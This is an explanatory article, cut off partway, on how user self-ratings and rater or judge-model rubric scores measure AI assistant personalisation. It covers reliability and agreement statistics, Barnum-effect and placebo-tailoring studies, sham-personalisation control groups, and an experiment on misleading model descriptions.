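# User self-ratings and rubric scores as measures of how well an AI assistant personalises its replies

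## What users' self-ratings and raters' rubric scores measure

An AI assistant personalises a reply when it uses information about the user, such as a line in a profile or a memory of earlier conversations, to change the reply. People who build or study assistants mostly use two measures to judge whether the change worked. A user self-rating is the user's own score for how well the assistant adapted its reply to her. A rubric score rates the reply against written criteria, and comes from either an outside rater (a person scoring a reply written for someone else) or a judge model (a language model that does the scoring).

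Users' self-ratings and raters' rubric scores often disagree, partly because of noise and partly because users and raters judge different things with different information. Separating these causes takes a little measurement theory, mostly from educational testing and research on how people classify texts.

### A nurse's question

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant what happens when someone on warfarin starts taking co-trimoxazole. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the antibiotic co-trimoxazole strengthens this effect, so the patient may bleed. The assistant has a profile showing that the nurse has worked on a surgical ward for twelve years, so its reply skips the basics. It warns that her patient's INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) may rise within days, suggests asking the prescriber about an early repeat test or a different antibiotic, and lists the signs of bleeding to check for.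 A generic reply, meaning one produced without information about the user, would have explained what warfarin is for and advised her to speak to a health professional.

The nurse then sees the statement "The assistant adapted its explanation to my background" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). An outside rater gets the reply, the profile and an anchored rubric, which describes in words what a reply must do to earn each score level:

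| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Works against the user's background: addresses her as a patient, say, or assumes training she lacks, so that she could not use the explanation as it stands. |
| 2 | Takes no account of the background: would suit any adult reader equally well. |
| 3 | Mentions the background or borrows some professional vocabulary, but explains and recommends the same things as a reply for any reader. |
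| 4 | Chooses explanations and recommendations that suit a nurse, with one or two lapses, such as defining a term every nurse knows. |
| 5 | Matches a nurse's knowledge and duties throughout: explains nothing she plainly knows and omits nothing she needs in order to act. |

The rubric's written levels limit how much two raters can differ over what a 3 means. The seven-point self-rating item has no written levels, so one nurse's 6 may be another's 4. Researchers can make a self-rating more reliable by asking several related questions, as *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) does with a published four-item scale. They can also tailor a rubric to the user by basing its levels on that person's preferences, as Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) do in *PREFDISCO*.

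### Adaptation, fit and perception

The nurse's item and the rubric both refer to adapting, but an evaluator might want to know about three separate things. Actual adaptation is how information about the user changed the reply. In this case, the reply left out a definition of warfarin and added advice about blood tests. Fit is how well the reply suits the nurse's needs, knowledge and style, whatever the reason. Perceived personalisation is her impression that the assistant made the reply for her.

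Any of these can occur without the others. An assistant that finds "surgical ward" in her profile and responds with a page of enzyme kinetics has adapted a great deal, but the reply fits her badly. If a hospital sets its assistant to answer everyone at a clinical level, the reply may fit her well without being adapted to her. A reply could also open with "As an experienced nurse, you'll know" and continue with the same text everyone gets. She might well give it a 6, although it is sham personalisation, meaning generic material presented to people as if it had been made for them. Good adaptation can go almost unnoticed, because much of it consists of leaving out what she already knew.

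Attempts to personalise replies seem to fail often. In tests of 21 language models, Li, Bose and colleagues found that 29.0% of attempts matched the user's preferences worse than a generic reply did. The users were simulated and a model did the grading, so the exact figure may not hold for people. The result is still a good reason not to assume that adapting a reply improves it.

Personalisation can also affect what users do without changing their opinion of the assistant. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), AI advice that drew on participants' own context changed their decisions. Participants also rated the AI on eight measures, including response quality, likeability and trust. Personalisation had a statistically significant effect on only one of these, how strongly participants felt the AI had influenced their decision, which rose from 4.46 to 5.20. None of the eight was a rating of how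 well the AI adapted to them, so the result is evidence against using general satisfaction as a stand-in for personalisation, but is less informative about a direct question like the nurse's.

When researchers ask them directly, users notice a difference on average. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations about relationships, compared two personalised conditions with a control. Participants in the personalised conditions rated their model as more personalised than control participants did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen participant from a personalised condition would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen control participant about 70% of the time. This is a respectable difference between groups, but such ratings are a weak basis for deciding whether any single reply was personalised.

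### What each judge can see

The nurse is better placed to judge fit, because she knows what she already understood, what she was worried about and how much time she had. But to answer the item, she also has to judge whether the assistant adapted its reply to her, and for that she would need to know what it would have written for someone else. She rarely sees that text, so she can only guess at it, perhaps from how assistants have answered her before or from obvious cues such as the mention of her job.

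Researchers can give users the missing comparison. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a study in which participants saw two replies to the same situation, one personalised and one not, in random order. The replies differed in features such as timing, communication style and how much the assistant did without asking.

Users' judgements of personalisation may depend a good deal on whether they see one reply or two. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 13 users of a data platform answer two timed sets of exam questions, one with an assistant that adjusted to their expertise and one with the ordinary version. After each set, the participants rated how well the replies reflected their expertise, from 1 to 5. The adapted assistant scored 2.92 and the ordinary one 3.00. Four of the novices later compared pairs of replies to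 their own earlier questions, and chose the adapted reply as the better match for their expertise in 85.7% of cases (12 of 14). Seeing both replies may have revealed an adaptation that the separate ratings missed. The researchers instead attribute the difference to the novices no longer being timed, since the replies written for novices were longer and slower to arrive. Because only four people compared replies, and they both saw two replies and had no time limit, the study cannot separate these explanations.

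An outside rater can always compare replies generated with the user's profile and without it. A language model seldom gives the same answer twice, so some differences would appear even without a profile, and it helps to generate several replies of each kind. A reply can also match the topic of someone's profile without matching the person. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study with 80 participants, addressed this by comparing replies with several kinds of background information. In all six types of session, replies were closer to the participant's own information on the subject at hand than to the average of that participant's information on other subjects. In a stricter comparison, with other participants' information on the same subject, the differences were small and remained significant after correction for multiple testing in only three session types.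 The study measured perceived personalisation separately, on a scale from 1 to 5.

A judge model can do a rougher version of this check. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), the researchers had a judge model read each reply alongside the user's profile and answer yes or no to whether the reply was personalised. They also had it separate explicit from implicit personalisation, reasoning that explicit personalisation could be "functionally indistinguishable from a generic response". Level 3 of the nurse's rubric is for replies of that kind.

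A rater knows the user only through her profile or history, and how well a reply suits her depends on things that may be missing from both. Li, Bose and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants technical terms when she is revising for a medical exam but plain language when she is having a medical emergency herself. Her profile is the same in both situations, so a rater who gives the technical reply a 5 may have applied the rubric faithfully and still have misjudged how well it suits her.

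### Validity and reliability

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. An instrument therefore has no validity apart from how its scores are interpreted and used. If the nurse answers 6, that is decent evidence that she felt the reply was for her. It is weaker evidence that the reply fitted her, because a friendly tone or a quick response could also have raised her rating. It is even weaker evidence that the profile changed the reply.

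Reliability is the consistency of scores. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as the extent to which they are consistent across different occasions, different editions of a test or different raters. The standard model, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, set out in detail, splits each observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

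The name "true score" misleads people. It means the average score that would emerge over endless repetitions of the same procedure, and it need not be the truth about the reply. If the model's assumptions hold, the variance of the observed scores (a measure of their spread) is the sum of the variances of the two parts, and reliability is the share that true scores contribute:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

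Suppose self-ratings of many replies have a variance of 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from true scores and 0.8 from error. The reliability is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60. The error is typically about 0.9 points (the square root of 0.8), so a nurse whose long-run average would be 5 will often answer 4 or 6.

A reliability estimate depends on what counts as repeating the measurement. Lee and Harris stress that no definition is right for every purpose, and that the investigator has to choose one to suit the intended use. An evaluator can ask a user the same question again a week later, but she may remember her first answer, which would make her ratings look more consistent than they are. The evaluator can instead ask her several similar questions in one sitting, but then day-to-day changes in her mood aren't counted as error. For rubric scores, the natural repetition is a second rater's score. These procedures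 estimate different quantities, so a reliability of 0.60 means little unless the reader knows which one produced it.

Constant bias does not lower reliability, since a rater who marks every reply one point too low is still consistent. More importantly for personalisation, two measures can both be highly reliable and still disagree if they measure different things. Suppose a hundred replies all greet the user by profession, but half then continue with the generic text. Users might rate all of them warmly, week after week. Raters who have the generic replies for comparison would give that half a 3, and a second panel of raters would do the same. More careful scoring would not remove the disagreement, because users are reporting their impression of a reply, while raters are reporting how it differs from the generic one.

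### How far two judges agree

Suppose the nurse and one rater each judge 100 replies written for her, either approving or rejecting each one. The nurse approves 80 and the rater approves 50.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User approves** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| **User rejects** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 15 = 60 replies, so percent agreement is 60%. That sounds tolerable until one works out how often they would agree by luck. If each kept the same approval rate but paid no attention to the replies, both would approve 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of them and both would reject 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

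kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. A widely used scale labels values up to 0.20 slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair and 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. McHugh finds those labels far too generous for health research and would place little confidence in anything below 0.60. The 95% confidence interval for the nurse and her rater, calculated with McHugh's formula, runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, so 100 replies are barely enough to show that they agree beyond chance.

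Kappa can also fall far below percent agreement when one answer dominates. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples in which percent agreement was 94.2% and kappa only 0.555. Different approval rates also limit how high kappa can go. Even if the nurse had approved every reply the rater approved, they would have agreed on only 70 of the 100, and kappa would have been 0.40. Much of the gap between 0.20 and 1 is therefore due to her leniency. The table shows this more plainly than any coefficient does, since she alone approved 35 replies and he alone approved 5.

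Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For two judges making a yes-or-no decision, the ratio is the number of replies they disagree on times one less than the total number of judgements, divided by the product of the yes and no counts. The nurse and the rater made 200 judgements between them, 130 approvals and 70 rejections, and disagreed on 40 replies. So alpha is 1 − (199 × 40) / (130 × 70), or about 0.13.

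That is lower than kappa because alpha calculates chance agreement from the two judges' pooled answers, so a difference in leniency counts as disagreement, whereas kappa uses each judge's own approval rate. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this as a serious fault in kappa because systematic disagreement can inflate it. Alpha also works with any number of judges, with missing scores and with graded scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In their worked example, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation used the order of the steps and 0.48 when it counted every mismatch alike.

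I would apply alpha to the nurse and the rater with some caution, however.

Hayes and Krippendorff require judges who follow the same instructions and are common enough to be found elsewhere. Outside raters meet that condition, but the nurse does not, because nobody else can report her needs first-hand. A low alpha among the raters suggests a vague rubric or poor training, while a low alpha between the raters and the nurse may only mean that she knows something they do not.

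### When correlation is high and agreement is low

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, which is different from whether they agree. It is usually measured with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose the rater and the nurse both score five replies from 1 to 7. He gives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and she gives 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The correlation is 0.92, even though they never give the same score and hers are 2.2 points higher on average. Krippendorff's alpha for the same ten scores, treating the steps on the scale as equal, is exactly 0.

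Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating agreement between raters as a single concept is imprecise at best. Which kind of agreement matters depends on what the scores will be used to decide. A lenient judge is acceptable for deciding which of two assistants adapts better, provided the same judge scores both, but not for deciding whether replies reach level 4 on the rubric.

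Some study designs remove leniency altogether. The creative-work study had humans and a judge model compare campaigns head to head, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Preferring one campaign meant marking down another, so neither the humans nor the model could be lenient towards every campaign. Correlation is therefore a fair summary of how closely the two sets of ratings agreed, and it was 0.72.

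### Correcting for unreliability

Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If the nurse's ratings and the rater's scores both contain noise, their correlation will understate how closely the underlying judgements are related. Lee and Harris trace classical test theory to Charles Spearman's work of 1904 on correcting for this. The correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

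If self-ratings have a reliability of 0.60, rubric scores have a reliability of 0.50, and the two correlate at 0.30, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.50), or about 0.55. Noise therefore accounts for much of the weak correlation, but not all of it, because the corrected figure should be close to 1 if users and raters were judging the same quality.

Underestimating either reliability makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The formula also assumes that the errors of the two measures are unrelated. If the nurse and the rater both score long replies higher, regardless of how well the replies fit the nurse, part of the observed correlation comes from length, and the correction enlarges that part too. The correction also widens the confidence interval, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. With 100 replies,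 an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47, and dividing both ends by 0.55 gives 0.20 to 0.86.

A better remedy, where the budget allows, is to reduce the noise by averaging several raters. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain. Lee and Harris give it for a test made of two halves, and for k raters it becomes

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

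where r is the reliability of a single rater. Starting from 0.50, two raters give 0.67, three give 0.75 and four give 0.80. It takes nine to reach 0.90.

In the example, using four raters would raise the expected correlation with the nurse's ratings from 0.30 to about 0.38. An unlimited number would raise it only to 0.42, because her own ratings would still be noisy and she is the only person who can give them. By the same formula, doubling the number of items in her rating would raise its reliability from 0.60 to 0.75.

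The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and make independent errors. Ten raters who read the same thin profile will all lack the same information, so their average score will be very consistent but may be based on a nurse who is not much like the real one. Repeated runs of a single judge model are worse, since the model is likely to miss the same things on every run.

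## Generic text rated as personal when readers are told it was made for them

People tend to rate a text as more accurate or more useful when they believe that someone made it for them. Averaging the ratings of a thousand such people doesn't remove this error, because they share it. Most of the evidence comes from personality tests, health booklets and advertising. In the best studies, researchers kept the text the same and changed only what readers believed about it, which studies of AI assistants seldom do.

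### One personality sketch for a whole class

The best-known demonstration is in Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Thirty-nine students in his introductory psychology class had asked to take his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a test about such things as hobbies, reading matter and ambitions. A week after they filled it in, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most came from a newsstand astrology book.

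Before he revealed this, the students rated how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their own personality, each from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). They then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

| | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketch** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 4.26 |
| **Test** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 13 | 4.31 |

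Forer printed the distributions without the means, which is probably why later accounts vary between 4.26 and 4.3 for the sketch.

The students were more selective when judging single statements. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13. Nearly all (38) agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher. Students' ratings of the test, though, had no significant relation to how many statements they accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that overall evaluations mislead more than judgments of specific statements do. By the same reasoning, a nurse's view of whether an assistant explained terms she already knew is probably more reliable than her overall score for how well it adapted.

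His main argument is about personal validation, his term for checking a description by asking its subject whether it is right. Almost everyone will confirm a statement that is true of almost everyone, whether or not the test that supposedly produced it works. Suppose 95% of people accept a statement when a good test has picked it out for them, and 95% also accept it when it comes from an astrology book. Their acceptance is then no evidence that the test works. If the figures were 90% and 30%, each acceptance would triple the odds that the test was working. He therefore wanted clients to confirm a variety of predictions that differ from one client to the next. "A practical answer for someone with a busy job" would fail that requirement, because most working adults would accept it.

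The classroom trick had no comparison group, so the 4.26 cannot show how much the students' names on the sketches contributed. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research that followed, object to treating the students as gullible. People accept many such statements because the statements fit, and because they have nothing to compare them with. (The effect takes its name from the circus owner P. T. Barnum, whose formula was to have a little something for everybody.)

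In 1972 Snyder and Larson gave people the same general sketch, telling some that it had been derived specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as a more accurate description of themselves. Dickson and Kelly list several replications, along with two experiments that found no significant difference. On balance, telling readers that a text was made for them seems to raise their accuracy ratings, although part of the gap could come from lower ratings among those told it is generally true.

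The wording of the question also matters. In a 1977 experiment described by Dickson and Kelly, Greene asked people whether a general sketch was accurate and, separately, whether it described them as a unique person. They rated it accurate but not unique, and realised that it would suit their classmates equally well. In 1984 Harris and Greene compared general sketches with genuine test results and deliberately inverted results. People found the general sketches the most accurate of the three and the least individual.

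This is fairly encouraging for anyone designing a self-rating. Asking "Would this reply have suited most people equally well?" at least prompts a comparison the user would otherwise miss, whereas "Was this reply right for you?" makes it easy to say yes to any decent generic reply. But the inverted results also scored higher on individuality than the general sketches did, so a reply rated as individual may just be odd.

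### Booklets with the same advice

Readers of a personality sketch need only agree with it. Health researchers have tested whether signs of personalisation also change how people take advice. In a method called placebo tailoring, they vary how personal a text looks while keeping its substantive advice the same.

*Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005) built on an earlier experiment in which Webb, Brandon and other colleagues gave 240 adult smokers one of three booklets. The content about smoking was identical, but one booklet was standard, one had a few signs of personalisation and one had many. The more personal the booklet looked, the better smokers rated it. Readiness to quit and confidence in quitting showed only trends in the same direction. The effect on readiness was greater among smokers who had expected more from tailored materials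 beforehand.

Webb tried to raise those expectations herself in the follow-up, which is apparently the study she and her colleagues published in 2007. She randomly assigned 205 smokers to a standard or a highly personalised booklet. Within each group, she first sent some of them a letter promoting the kind of booklet they would get. She measured expectations seven to ten days later and then posted the booklets.

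The personalised booklet did better on smokers' evaluation of the content, their readiness to quit, how much thought they gave to the material and their progress towards quitting. For the letters, her summary lists improvements in the first three but not in progress towards quitting. She also measured confidence in quitting, but her summary doesn't list it among the improvements for either the booklet or the letters.

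Some of the letters promoted the standard booklet, so a letter may help even without promising personalisation. A promise of quality may have much the same effect. An evaluator who introduces an assistant as "our new personalised system" therefore risks raising scores through both promises, and would face a related problem if the introduction misdescribed what the system can do.

*Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment* (Valle, Queen and colleagues, 2018), a much larger experiment, found that telling people a health report was tailored for them made no difference to their engagement or their opinion of the report. The researchers recruited 1,945 people online, asked about their smoking, exercise, diet or weight, and gave each of them a feedback report. An introductory message told some that the report was tailored especially for them and others that it was based on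 research. The message affected people's confidence in changing their behaviour only in combination with other features of the text, and not in a consistent direction.

This result deserves weight because of the sample size, but the groups' conditions differed only slightly. Everyone received a tailored report, and everyone clicked a link to what the website called their personalised report. The people in the "standard" group thus had two good reasons to think that the report was about them. The experiment shows that one more sentence saying so had little effect, but it did not test what effect that sentence would have with a generic report.

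### Perceived and actual personalisation

In 2016, the advertising researcher Cong Li ran three experiments to test separately the effects of personalising a message and of the recipient believing it was personalised. Recipients sometimes mistook personalised messages for generic ones, and vice versa. Messages worked better when people perceived them as personalised, whether or not they were.

In a marketing blog post, *Web Personalisation is more complicated than you thought*, Jones (2015) describes what appear to be the same experiments. Addressing people by their real names made them no more interested in an offer than "Dear Consumer" did, and using somebody else's name put them off. In another experiment, an advertisement for the kind of holiday a person preferred worked equally well whether or not it named their favourite destination.

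This does not show that actual personalisation has no effect. Experimenters can randomly assign who gets a personalised message, but not who perceives it as personalised. Someone may say an advertisement seemed meant for her because she liked it, and the correlation between liking and perceived personalisation will then look like an effect of perception. Lambillotte, Magrofuoco and colleagues add in *Enhancing playful customer experience with personalization* that measuring both liking and perceived personalisation with questionnaires can hide the effect of actual personalisation, because one person's answers on the same kind of scale tend to be correlated anyway.

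A laboratory experiment with a shopping website used eye-tracking alongside questionnaires. Customers reported a more playful, absorbing experience only if they perceived the content as personalised. Actual personalisation didn't change how long they spent on the site, but it drew more of their attention to their favourite products, which led them to choose those products whether or not they had noticed any personalisation. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had used only questionnaires. *Annie, Are You Okay?* found something similar with AI advice, which changed people's decisions but not most of their ratings.

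### A machine adjusted to nobody

Users who rate sham personalisation higher might be reporting a benefit they didn't get. Alternatively, believing that something was made for them might actually change what they get out of it. A trial of fake pain relief comes closest to testing this.

In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023), volunteers had painful heat applied to their forearms and rated the pain from 0 to 100. For half of the heat pulses, they were connected to a machine that supposedly reduced pain. The machine was a defunct stimulator with dials and flashing lights, and a hidden device gave a barely perceptible current too weak to treat anything. All the volunteers gave saliva for a sham genetic test and wore electrodes for a sham skin test. The experimenter told one group that the results would be used to personalise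 the machine, and turned its dials in front of them. The control group received an explanation of about the same length, but were told that the tests were for eligibility.

The researchers then ran a conditioning phase, in which they secretly lowered the heat whenever the machine was on so that it seemed to work. In the test phase, they kept the heat the same with the machine on or off and measured the placebo effect as the difference between the two sets of ratings.

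| | Reduction in pain intensity, "personalised" | Reduction in pain intensity, control |
|---|---|---|
| **First study (17 people)** | 38% | 19% |
| **Second study (85 people)** | 11% | 3% |

The first study was too small to establish much, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The second, which was preregistered, found a smaller but statistically significant difference. On the 100-point scale, ratings fell by 5.8 points in the personalised group and 1.4 in the control group.

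Some features of the trial are evidence against a mere reporting bias. The research assistant who ran the pain task did not know which group each volunteer was in, which reduces the pressure to please whoever had set up the machine. Each volunteer served as her own comparison, so a general tendency to give low pain ratings would cancel out. The two groups also had similar expectations of the machine. The personalised group expected slightly less from it than the control group before the conditioning phase (5.9 against 6.1 out of 10) and slightly more afterwards (6.7 against 6.0), but the difference between the groups was not significant. People who were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear would probably have exaggerated their expectations too.

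The expectation result is also a problem for the other explanation. If believing in the machine reduced the pain, one would expect the personalised group to have believed in it more. Sandra and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear and suggest that receiving something personal may have contributed by improving the volunteers' mood. The volunteers knew what the experimenter had told them about the machine, and every outcome was self-reported. The researchers also predicted that the personalised group would report fewer side effects, but it did not.

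The trial therefore leaves the question open, although it makes the crudest kind of politeness an unlikely explanation. The distinction is blurred for pain, because how much something hurts depends largely on how it feels to the person. It is clearer for a reply about warfarin. If the nurse reads the reply more carefully because she thinks it was written for her, as Webb's smokers seem to have done with their booklets, she may remember more of the warning signs, and a short quiz could show it. If the label only makes her more generous, her rating will rise but her quiz result will stay the same. To tell these effects apart, an evaluator needs at least one outcome that does not depend on the user's opinion.

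### Good news seems more personal

The content of a text can also make it feel personal, even when none of it comes from information about the reader. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 238 people. They answered questions about astrology and personality, then played an investment game, dividing $10,000 of pretend money among three categories of risk over ten rounds. Afterwards they read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and a personality assessment. Lee had fixed the predictions in advance and randomly assigned half of the participants to receive favourable ones, such as being a rational investor with higher returns, and the other half unfavourable ones, such as being an impulsive investor with lower returns.

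She expected the favourable predictions to seem more personalised, and they did. Averaged over the three supposed sources, they scored 5.18 out of 7 for personalisation, against 3.70 for the unfavourable ones. They also scored higher for validity, reliability and usefulness, but by less. The personalisation gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, slightly larger than the gap real personalisation produced in *Tailored to you*. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and different people, but it suggests that flattering content alone could produce as large a difference as an evaluator hopes to see from a working system.

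The ratings may reflect perceived accuracy as well as flattery. Participants had just played the game and had some idea of how they had played it. If most of them thought they had been sensible, "impulsive" would have seemed wrong to them, and a low rating for personalisation would have been reasonable. Dickson and Kelly report the same objection to older experiments on favourable sketches, which is that changing how flattering a statement is also changes how many people it is true of. Lee had no group with neutral predictions, so her results cannot show whether favourable predictions raised the ratings or unfavourable ones lowered them.

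In a user study, if the personalised replies are warmer than the generic ones or agree with the user more, that may explain some of the difference in self-ratings. The generic replies therefore need to be about as favourable to the user as the personalised ones.

### Appeals written for somebody else

These findings do not mean that readers will accept any text. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, on short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts: two generic, two written for the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and two written for the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal aimed at young, secular, left-leaning women. A person wrote one post in each pair and a language model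 wrote the other. The researchers did not tell participants who had written the posts or that any were personalised.

In both experiments, readers rated the language model's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.55 for mismatched posts, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for correctly personalised posts, so correct personalisation brought no improvement over generic text. If users rate an assistant's replies in the same way, their ratings will be better for detecting clumsy personalisation than for recognising good personalisation.

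The human-written posts showed no such pattern. In the second experiment, they averaged 4.44 when mismatched, 4.40 when generic and 4.53 when personalised, and these differences were not significant. The human writers may have tailored their posts less heavily, leaving readers less to notice. The language model's posts were the same in both experiments, so the second experiment confirms the result with new readers but not with new texts.

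The donation results are less clear. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. Caffier and colleagues report that mismatched posts reduced donations in the first experiment. In the second, mismatched posts raised an average of 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as the 11.1% for generic posts, while correctly personalised posts raised 13.7%. The second experiment is another case in which people's behaviour did not match their ratings, since personalisation by the language model had no effect on persuasiveness ratings but personalised posts as a whole raised more money.

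These experiments limit how far the earlier results apply. The students' personality sketches fitted nearly everyone and the smokers' booklets gave advice that any smoker could use, so neither contained much for a reader to reject. The mismatched appeals differed from their readers on every attribute, readers could compare all six posts on one page, and nobody had told them that the posts were for them. An obvious next experiment is to test whether a "written for you" label would have made readers overlook the mismatch. I would guess that the label would help with a small mismatch and backfire with a large one.

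### What a sham-personalisation group adds

The usual test of a personalised assistant compares it with a generic one. If users know which one they have, or can tell from a line such as "Since you work on a surgical ward", the comparison mixes the effect of the replies with the effect of what users believe about them. A sham-personalisation group separates the two effects. Its members answer the same profile questions as everyone else and are also told that the assistant is using their answers, but they get generic replies.

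Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns nurses to four groups and asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the assistant adapted to them. The numbers are invented.

| | Told the reply is standard | Told the reply is personalised |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic reply** | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| **Adapted reply** | 4.3 | 5.2 |

A study with only the top-left and bottom-right groups would attribute the full 1.2-point benefit to the assistant's use of the profile. But 0.8 points of that benefit also appear in the sham group (top right), where replies were not adapted. Adaptation adds 0.4 points when users are told about it and 0.3 when they are not. An evaluator who can run only three groups should drop the bottom-left one, provided the product will tell users that it personalises replies.

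A 0.4-point difference is much harder to detect than a 1.2-point one. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study with about 25 people per group has an 80% chance of finding a 1.2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding a 0.4-point difference takes about 220 per group, because a difference one third the size needs about nine times as many people. A small study without a sham group can therefore easily produce an impressive result that comes mostly from telling readers the text was made for them.

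The sham condition must resemble the real one in everything except the use of the profile. Sandra and colleagues gave both groups the same tests and matched the length of the explanations. For an assistant, the generic replies should be as long, as prompt and as friendly as the adapted ones, and if the adapted replies open by mentioning the user's job, the sham replies should too. It is also worth asking participants at the end whether they believed what they were told. In the second pain study, the researchers excluded 12 people who had mentioned the placebo effect, six from each group.

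Another option is to give each nurse a reply that the assistant adapted to a different user, and tell her that it is for her. This keeps the specific detail that generic text lacks, and comes close to meeting Forer's demand for predictions that distinguish one client from another. But it can make the assistant look better than it is, because the donation experiments suggest that a badly mismatched text can do worse than a generic one. The assistant could then beat the swapped replies merely by avoiding a bad mismatch. Swapped replies are better than a generic sham for testing whether the adaptation suited this user in particular, but worse for testing whether adapting the reply was worth the trouble.

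Even a good sham group corrects only the average rating. In an exploratory analysis, Sandra and colleagues found that people with a strong wish to be different from others responded more to the machine presented as personalised. If users of an assistant vary in the same way, subtracting 0.8 from one nurse's score will not show how she would have rated the replies without the label. Equal ratings in the sham and adapted groups also would not prove that the profile had no effect on the replies or on what nurses did with them.

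An evaluator can also use sham replies to test raters, by mixing some that open with the user's profession into the replies that outside raters or a judge model score against the rubric. If many of these sham replies score above 3, the raters are responding to the same cue as the users.

Because the method deceives participants, researchers owe them an explanation afterwards and must collect the ratings before giving it. Three weeks after revealing his trick, Forer asked 32 of his students to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower number.

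## User ratings after a misleading description of the AI system

People who try a new chatbot have usually heard claims about how good it is from an advertisement, a leaderboard or a colleague. These claims can change their ratings, just as telling readers that a text was made for them can. Several experiments have tested this effect by giving people the same system with different descriptions. One of them also used a judge model to score the work people produced, so its user ratings and rubric scores come from the same sessions.

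### One model, three descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 American crowdworkers to one of six language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a weak, a middling and a strong model from Anthropic's Claude family. Before using the model, each participant read a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants read about the model they would actually use. Another third (the oversold group) read about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest (the undersold group) read about a weaker one.

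Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to generate an image that matched a target, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made funny acronyms from sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10.

Participants rated the chatbot before and after the session on two scales. The usefulness scale ran from 1 to 5 and had nine items, such as "I found this chatbot useful", but four of them were about ease of use. The perceived-intelligence scale ran from 1 to 7 between opposites such as "incompetent" and "competent". Participants also rated their confidence in doing each task with the chatbot, before and after the task, and afterwards reported whether the chatbot had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

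GPT-5 scored the submissions from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task, and the researchers averaged the scores from three runs. The criteria for acronyms, for example, were amusement, novelty, coherence and harmlessness. The rubric described scores of 1 and 5 in words but not the scores in between.

### How well the judge model agreed with people

To check GPT-5's scores, three people from the researchers' lab scored 54 submissions for each task without knowing those scores or which model or description the participant had been given. The average rank correlation was 0.301 between GPT-5 and the raters and 0.298 between pairs of raters, which Morabito and colleagues consider similar levels of agreement.

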